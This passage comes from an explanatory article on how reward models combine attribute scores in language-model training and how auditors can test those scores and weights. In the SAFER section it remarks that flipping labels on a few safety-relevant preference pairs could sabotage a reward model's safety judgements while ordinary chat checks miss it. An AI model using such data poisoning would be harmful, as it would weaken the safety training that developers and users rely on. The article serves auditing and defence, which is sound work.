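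The formula explains only some of the results. In a test of instruction following, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy still dropped well below its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the formula covers only a single step, and they offer a second explanation based on the geometry of each model's training problem. Some of the quantities in that explanation require too much computation for modern language models, so developers can't yet use it in practice to predict interference.

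Their remedy, COVER, raises an attribute's weight whenever its average covariance falls below a target, and never lowers a weight. The table compares the plain sum with COVER at the highest target tested on MATH-500.

| | Plain sum | COVER |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 0.358 | 0.435 |
| Drop from peak accuracy | 0.149 | 0.101 |
| Final conciseness | 0.959 | 0.859 |
| Accuracy's share of the total weight at the end | 33% | 74% |

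The covariance never reached this target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. Targets of 0.15 or lower barely helped the small model, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved reliably only at a target of 0.10. COVER didn't stop the summaries from collapsing. It also makes the starting weights a poor guide to the tradeoff, since accuracy's share of the total weight rose from a third to about three quarters.

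### Making a bad score count more than a very good one

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, change the scores instead of the weights. Each score passes through a log-sigmoid function before the addition:

u = log σ(r1 − ref1) + ... + log σ(rk − refk)

Here ref is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough for that prompt. As in Bradley-Terry training, σ(r − ref) is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference on that attribute. Adding the logs of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so u is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every attribute. This assumes that people judge each attribute independently, which would be false if there were a halo effect.

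In an example from the paper, two answers have the same raw total:

| | Chance of beating the reference on attribute 1 | Chance on attribute 2 | Sum of raw scores above the references | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | −0.21 |
| Answer B | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | −0.81 |

Training on the raw sum favours neither answer, whereas training on u can raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of 1.8.

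The function also makes further gains on an already good attribute count for less. With raw scores, improving from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference is worth as much as improving from 50% to 91%. With the log-sigmoid, the second improvement is worth about 65 times as much as the first.

No term can rise above zero, so excellent helpfulness can't make up for a harmlessness score far below its reference. But when both scores are well below their references, the function is almost a straight line, so a one-point gain in one score offsets a loss of about one point in the other, as in a plain sum.

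Wang and colleagues tested this with a small PaLM 2 policy and separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained on HH-RLHF. An answer won if it beat the starting model's median on both attributes. They compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw scores. The log-sigmoid policies won more often at every distance from the starting model, and their lead was largest after a lot of training, when the raw-sum policies got worse. The log-sigmoid sum also did better in best-of-N sampling, which involves no policy training, so the way the scores were combined must itself have helped. However, the network used to determine wins was trained on the same HH-RLHF preferences and would share any flaws in them.

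The formula has no weights, but the reference levels have a similar effect. With a lower helpfulness reference, answers count as helpful enough sooner, and training shifts towards harmlessness. For policy training, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers, partly because a helpfulness weight of 0.6 had worked best in the plain sum.

A later method from Google DeepMind makes these choices more explicit. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below a threshold and used a logarithm to shrink gains above it. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained on a plain sum in 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. They chose the settings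 with the highest average of these two win rates on validation data, which gives equal weight to gains in either.

### Adding first or normalising first

Many developers now train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) showed that this step can erase differences between combinations of scores. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither.

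| The other answer earns | Combined scores | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both rewards | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

When GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, an answer that earns both gets the same training signal as an answer that earns only one. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results and then rescales them across the whole batch. This distinguishes the two cases, but not every combination of rewards. If one answer earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, the signal still cancels out when the rewards have equal weights.

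In a test of calling software tools, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 30.2% under GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its answers correctly, compared with 76.3% under GRPO.

Normalising the scores separately didn't make the weights reliable, however. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer correctly in at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this change, adjusting the length weight also had a more consistent effect. Like Llama 2's written rule, the change stops a high score on an easy attribute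 from offsetting a failure on a more important one.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that normalising each reward across a batch also in effect divides its weight by the reward's standard deviation. Two rewards with weights of 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 get effective weights of 2 and 10 on the raw scores. If the rewards are instead added before normalising, the one with the widest range can dominate. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), a single reward accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total.

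When rewards are correlated, their sum counts whatever they share more than once. Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction for this, but with two rewards it can reverse the effect of the smaller weight. In a maths experiment, accuracy had a weight of 1 and format a weight of 0.3, and the two rewards were nearly identical. The format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 despite its positive weight. With weights a and b, the reversal happens when the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). For the correctness and helpfulness weights of NVIDIA's 340B model, 0.74 and 0.30, that limit is about 0.70. Human ratings of the two attributes in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94, so the correction could train a policy to be less helpful.

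Even after separate normalisation, a high score can still pay for a low one. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a method from Apple, replace the average of the normalised scores Z with a soft minimum:

advantage = −(1/k) log( average of exp(−k Z) )

A larger k gives more influence to the lowest score. Normalised scores of 2 and −1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5, but at k = 2 the first pair has a combined score of −0.65 and the second has 0.5. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 0.254 at its best, compared with 0.207 for GDPO. But if the lowest score is low because the scorer is unreliable, training concentrates on noise.

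### What an auditor needs besides the weights

Two developers could publish the same weights and still train towards different tradeoffs, so an auditor needs the full calculation that turns attribute scores into a training signal. This includes any transformation and its reference levels or thresholds, whether scores are normalised before or after they are added, and any changes to the weights during training.

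The auditor also needs the trained policy's score on each attribute, before and after training. In the Qwen3 maths study, equal weights raised the average of the accuracy, format and length scores from 46.0 to 75.4, but accuracy fell from 55.9 to 37.5. A method that adapted the weights raised accuracy to 60.7, but its average was only 66.8, so anyone choosing by the average alone would have picked the less accurate policy.

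The GDPO model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.207 but fell to 0.042 by the end of training, so a developer should say which saved version the scores describe. The scores should also come from a judge other than the reward model used in training.

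## Can an auditor trust the labels and the weights?

Published weights and per-attribute results help an auditor only if the score labelled "correctness" responds to correctness and a weight of 0.8 has roughly the effect a reader would expect.

### Three tests of a head

The most direct way to test a label is to compare pairs of answers that differ in only one attribute. For example, an auditor can insert a factual error into a correct answer and check whether the correctness score falls.

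An auditor can also compare the heads' scores on many ordinary answers. If the correctness and complexity scores almost always rise and fall together, at least one of the two labels is doubtful, unless human ratings of those qualities are just as closely correlated.

The remaining test looks for unwanted responses. The auditor changes something that should move one score alone, either in the text or inside the network, and checks that the other scores stay put. These made-up results show why that matters:

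| Change to the answer | Correctness score | Verbosity score |
|---|---|---|
| One factual error inserted | −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Empty sentences added | +0.4 | +1.1 |

The correctness head gives lower scores to responses with errors, as it should, but it also gives higher scores to padded ones. An auditor who tested only the effect of errors would have approved it.

Some scores should change together by definition. HelpSteer's helpfulness rating is an overall judgment, so a factual error should lower both helpfulness and correctness. The auditor has to read the rating guidelines before deciding which scores should not change.

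### Changing one attribute and nothing else

Pairs that differ in only one attribute are hard to find. If an auditor compares the scores of positive and negative film reviews, and the negative ones contain more typos, the difference in scores reflects the typos as well as the sentiment. A language model can rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment, but it tends to make other changes too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when instructed to change nothing else.

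In one of their tests, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. After GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, as if the reward model penalised opening vowels. GPT-4o then rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so the whole difference had come from the typos, which the first rewrite had removed.

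RATE therefore compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

effect = average of [ r(rewritten with the attribute) − r(rewritten without it) ]

GPT-4o rewrote one text once and the other twice, so side effects such as corrected typos appear in both and cancel out.

The correction can be large. In one published example, ArmoRM gave a combined score of 0.117 to a forum post about the history of shooter games, written without capital letters. The score rose to 0.155 when GPT-4o made the post longer and fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.038 points with a single rewrite but only 0.007 with the double rewrite. About four fifths of the apparent reward for length in this example came from something else, probably the tidier writing.

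For several leading reward models, including ArmoRM, simply comparing existing answers gave much larger estimates than RATE of how length, complexity and helpfulness affect the score. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about the raw correlations between score and length that the ODIN paper and others reported, but it doesn't explain why policies wrote longer answers after training.

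The method is valid if GPT-4o's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score is additive. That is plausible for typos but less so for length, because lengthening an answer may add facts and shortening it again may remove different ones. Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. When GPT-4o had to rewrite a neutral question about folding clothes in a negative tone, it asked whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

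Reber and colleagues applied RATE to ArmoRM's combined score, not to its separate heads. An auditor could use the same rewritten texts to test all nineteen heads, because ArmoRM outputs every score at once. The results would expand the table above to a row for each attribute and a column for each head.

### Explaining a preference by trying to reverse it

RATE gives an average effect over many answers, whereas *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single comparison. GPT-4o writes 15 versions of the preferred answer, each worse on a different attribute, such as clarity or harmlessness, and 15 better versions of the rejected answer. If a change reverses the reward model's preference, that attribute probably mattered; otherwise, it mattered less.

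Changing an attribute in many comparisons gives its flip rate, the share of cases in which the change reversed the preference. As a check, the researchers compared three reward models, only one of which had been trained on harmlessness data. That model was clearly more sensitive to harmful content than the other two.

Two reward models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. In one case, both preferred a reply that didn't reveal private information about the owner of a phone number, so both would count as correct on a benchmark such as RewardBench. The model without harmlessness training reversed its preference when the reply became less polite, less assertive or less relevant, so its ranking depended heavily on manner. Of the five changes that lowered the other model's score most, only those to sensitivity and informativeness reversed its preference.

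The method also exposed a fault in reward models, which sometimes scored rude replies above polite ones. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 pairs, each with a polite reply such as "What do you mean?" and a version with "the hell" inserted. Five reward models scored the rude version higher in 15% to 75% of the pairs, depending on the model. The 15% came from a Skywork model that was then among the leaders on RewardBench.

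GPT-4o was instructed to make the answer worse overall as well as on the chosen attribute, so a reversal may reflect a general drop in quality. The method has no equivalent of RATE's second rewrite to correct for this.

All the reward models in the study output a single score. The method would work equally well on a score that combines several attributes. Jiang and colleagues point out that splitting a reward into attributes doesn't explain why a model gave each attribute its score, so an auditor who sees a correctness score of 2.1 still has to find out what in the text lowered it.

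A fixed list of attributes also limits what such tests can find. *RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers and describes in words a feature that might explain the scores. It then adds the feature to one answer and removes it from another, and accepts the explanation only if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.

### How much overlap is too much

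A correlation between two heads' scores is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly the ratings they were trained on correlate. In HelpSteer2, human ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943, so a correctness head that only copied the helpfulness rating would account for 89% of the variation in correctness ratings. A correctness head can therefore predict the ratings accurately without having learned anything specific to correctness.

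The part of the correctness rating that helpfulness doesn't predict has a standard deviation of about 0.42 points on the 0-to-4 scale, which is less than the typical difference between two raters of the same answer. To check that the correctness head measures correctness and not just helpfulness, an auditor should test it on answers whose helpfulness and correctness ratings differ, because it will almost certainly look good on the rest either way.

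An auditor can also compare three of ArmoRM's heads: one trained on human ratings of helpfulness, one on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, and one on GPT-4's ratings of honesty. If the two helpfulness heads both measure helpfulness, they should agree with each other more than the two GPT-4-trained heads do. If the GPT-4-trained heads agree more closely, the scores may reflect GPT-4's rating habits more than the named qualities.

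Developers have less reason than auditors to worry about overlap. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) puts a head for overall preference and several attribute heads on one backbone. Its theory assumes that the attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference. This is reasonable, since people usually prefer answers they rate highly, but an attribute head that mostly tracks overall preference would also satisfy the assumption.

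### Tests inside the network

Editing the text shows whether a score changes, but not which part of the network changes it. Nadaf's reward-lens library adapts existing tools for studying language models to this problem. A head's coefficients define a direction in the network's features, and the library measures how far each layer moves the features along that direction.

ArmoRM is the library's hardest case because its weights change with the prompt. By default, the library averages the directions of the nineteen heads. Nadaf accepts this average as an approximation for overall analyses, but warns that treating any one direction as the true one would be misleading.

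The approximation is rough because an average gives every head, including verbosity, a weight of 1/19, or about 0.053. The average direction therefore rewards a high verbosity score, while ArmoRM itself penalised a high verbosity score in the model card's example. The library can also analyse each head's direction separately, which an audit of the labels needs. But Nadaf's results for "helpfulness" and "safety" are for categories of RewardBench pairs, not for ArmoRM's heads of those names.

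Nadaf's main finding is that the parts of the model that contributed most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most, so explanations of this kind can mislead. The library splits the score exactly into contributions from the two parts of each of the 32 layers. Nadaf then replaced each part's activations on the preferred answer with those from the rejected answer and measured how much the score changed. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On one pair of answers, part of Skywork's last layer contributed 5.6 points, but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing part of the first layer changed the score by 30.

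These averages come from one pair of answers per category, so the exact numbers aren't reliable. The distinction still matters because, although ArmoRM's weighted sum is exact from the heads onwards, a list of contributions from earlier in the model may be a poor guide to what would change the score.

Names for internal directions can be as misleading as names for heads. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting texts and added each to the network's activations. In the Skywork model, adding "confidence" raised the score by 0.77 per unit, and adding "hedging" raised it by 0.71. In ArmoRM, each raised it by 0.0063. Hedging is close to the opposite of confidence, so the two directions probably share something else, such as a general feature of fluent answers.

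The library also tests for known biases with pairs of short answers. ArmoRM rewarded a confident tone and Skywork penalised it, but this result comes from two pairs. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias.

Average accuracy can also mislead an auditor. When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the top neurons in their harmlessness models, average accuracy on helpfulness tasks barely changed, but accuracy rose by 18.5 points on one set of ordinary instructions and fell by 11.9 points on one set of adversarial ones. An auditor checking that the other scores don't change should therefore look at individual tasks as well as the average.

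### Finding safety features without a safety head

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for safety features in two reward models that each output a single score. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool SARM uses to split activations into features. For each feature, they compared its total activity h on the safer and less safe answers in a preference dataset:

contrast = (h(safer) − h(less safe)) / (h(safer) + h(less safe) + C)

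The constant C keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o read examples of the features with the strongest contrast and rated each feature's relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 features with the top rating. In a separate check on 500 features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating to more than 80%.

The researchers then used the 32 features to score each training pair by how clearly its preferred answer was the safer one. They trained new reward models after either removing the lowest-scoring pairs or reversing the labels of the highest-scoring ones. The table shows RewardBench accuracy.

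| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Remove 4% at random | 93.0 | 91.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| Remove the 4% with the lowest scores | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Reverse the 5% with the highest scores | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Removing suspect pairs improved safety by only about 2 points, and that was with 4% removed, the best of five amounts tested. Reversing the labels gave stronger evidence that the features track safety, because it lowered safety accuracy by about 20 points and left chat accuracy intact. Someone could sabotage a reward model the same way, and a check of ordinary chat would miss it.

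Shi and colleagues did all this without a safety head. An auditor who can inspect the network's internals doesn't need a separate score from the developer. The features still need names, though, and here the names depended on how GPT-4o interpreted examples.

### Why a weight isn't an attribute's influence

Even if every label is accurate, the weights can mislead an auditor about what determines the combined score. Composite indices such as university rankings, which also add up weighted scores, have the same problem. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally.

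If publications, teaching and administration are weighted equally and don't correlate, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total and the other two for 11% each. Rescaling all three to the same variance helps, but correlation can still make their shares unequal. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, they account for 39% of the variation each and publications for only 23%, though the weights are still equal.

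These percentages come from a formula that applies to any weighted sum R of attribute scores:

share of attribute i = wi Cov(ri, R) / Var(R)

Cov is covariance and Var is variance. The shares always add up to 1. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli credit the measure to the psychometricians Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight in 1968.

The share can be negative, which is why Paruolo and colleagues object to reading it as a portion of the variance. For an auditor of a reward model, a negative share can be informative. If verbosity has a weight of −0.4 but wordier answers still tend to get higher combined scores, verbosity's share is negative. This means the other attributes tend to raise the scores of wordier answers by more than the penalty lowers them.

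Paruolo and colleagues prefer a different measure: how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one attribute were held fixed. For straight-line relationships, this equals the squared correlation between the attribute and the total. They applied it to the 2009 Human Development Index, which ranks countries on four indicators:

| Indicator | Weight | Fall in variance if fixed |
|---|---|---|
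| Life expectancy | 33% | 80% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 78% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 81% |
| Income per person | 33% | 84% |

Enrolment has a third of life expectancy's weight but about the same influence. The indicators correlate at 0.70 to 0.81, so they rank countries in much the same way. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in cases like this.

For most of the indices studied, no set of positive weights would have given the indicators their stated importance. The same limit applies to helpfulness and correctness. If the two have equal spread and correlate at 0.943, a formula that puts all its weight on correctness still has a squared correlation of 0.89 with helpfulness. On this measure, positive weights can make correctness at most 12% more influential than helpfulness.

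An auditor should calculate these figures from covariances across many answers to one prompt, because training and best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same prompt. The covariances change as the policy learns, so figures calculated before training may not describe the answers the policy writes later.

### Two sets of weights that the data can hardly tell apart

NVIDIA's 70B formula gives helpfulness (h) a weight of 0.65 and correctness (c) a weight of 0.8. To see how much the choice matters, leave out the other three attributes and compare the formula with one that swaps the two weights:

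R1 = 0.65h + 0.8c

R2 = 0.8h + 0.65c

Assume again that both ratings have equal spread, scaled to a variance of 1, and correlate at 0.943. Then

Var(R1) = Var(R2) = 0.65² + 0.8² + 2 × 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.943 = 2.0432

Cov(R1, R2) = 2 × 0.65 × 0.8 + (0.65² + 0.8²) × 0.943 = 2.0419

The correlation between the two sums is 2.0419 / 2.0432, or 0.9994.

If the differences between answers follow a bell curve with the same correlations, the two formulas rank arccos(0.9994) / π of the pairs differently, or about 1.1%. In a dataset of 7,000 comparisons, that is about 80 pairs. The combined scores in those pairs are close, so the human labels will be noisy. If people agreed with the better formula 60% of the time, the split would be about 48 to 32, which is too small a lead to rule out chance. A search over benchmark results or a gate trained on preferences could produce either set of weights almost by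 accident.

However, the 80 pairs are not a random sample, because the formulas disagree only when one answer is more helpful and the other is more correct. Suppose a user asks for a persuasive speech based on a false claim. One answer writes the speech and scores 1 point higher on helpfulness. The other corrects the claim and scores 1 point higher on correctness. The correction scores 0.15 higher under R1, and the speech scores 0.15 higher under R2.

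Even a much larger change in the weights would alter few rankings, though it would greatly change the trade-off between helpfulness and correctness. NVIDIA's 340B formula has weights of 0.30 on helpfulness and 0.74 on correctness. Swapping them would change the ranking of about 4.6% of pairs under the same assumptions. But the original formula ranks the more helpful answer higher only if its lead on helpfulness is more than about 2.5 times its deficit on correctness. After the swap, a lead of just over 0.4 times the deficit would be enough.

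So the weights matter most when the scores conflict, which is rare in ordinary preference data. An auditor can write such cases deliberately. A few dozen pairs like the speech and the correction would separate R1 from R2 more clearly than thousands of everyday comparisons. The developer would also have to say which answer should win, a decision they can avoid if they just pick the weights with the best benchmark score.

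### Whether separate scores help people find faults

The best evidence that an auditor can trust the labels and the weights comes from ArmoRM's development. The separate scores helped Wang and colleagues notice and correct for the verbosity bias in most of the heads. However, they were the model's developers, and their correction relied on the verbosity head being accurate. In the maths training runs, separate scores also exposed the loss of accuracy that the rising total score would have hidden.

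Separate scores help outsiders mainly by giving them specific claims to challenge, which a single score does not. A critic can object to a large weight on code complexity for a vocabulary question, or show that padding raises a correctness score.

The case against separate scores is that they save an outside auditor very little work. In models with a single score, Jiang and colleagues found rude replies that reward models preferred, and Shi and colleagues found training pairs that weakened safety. A model with nineteen scores would need the same tests, because its labels may not match what the scores measure. Untested labels may even do harm if people take them as a reason to skip the tests.
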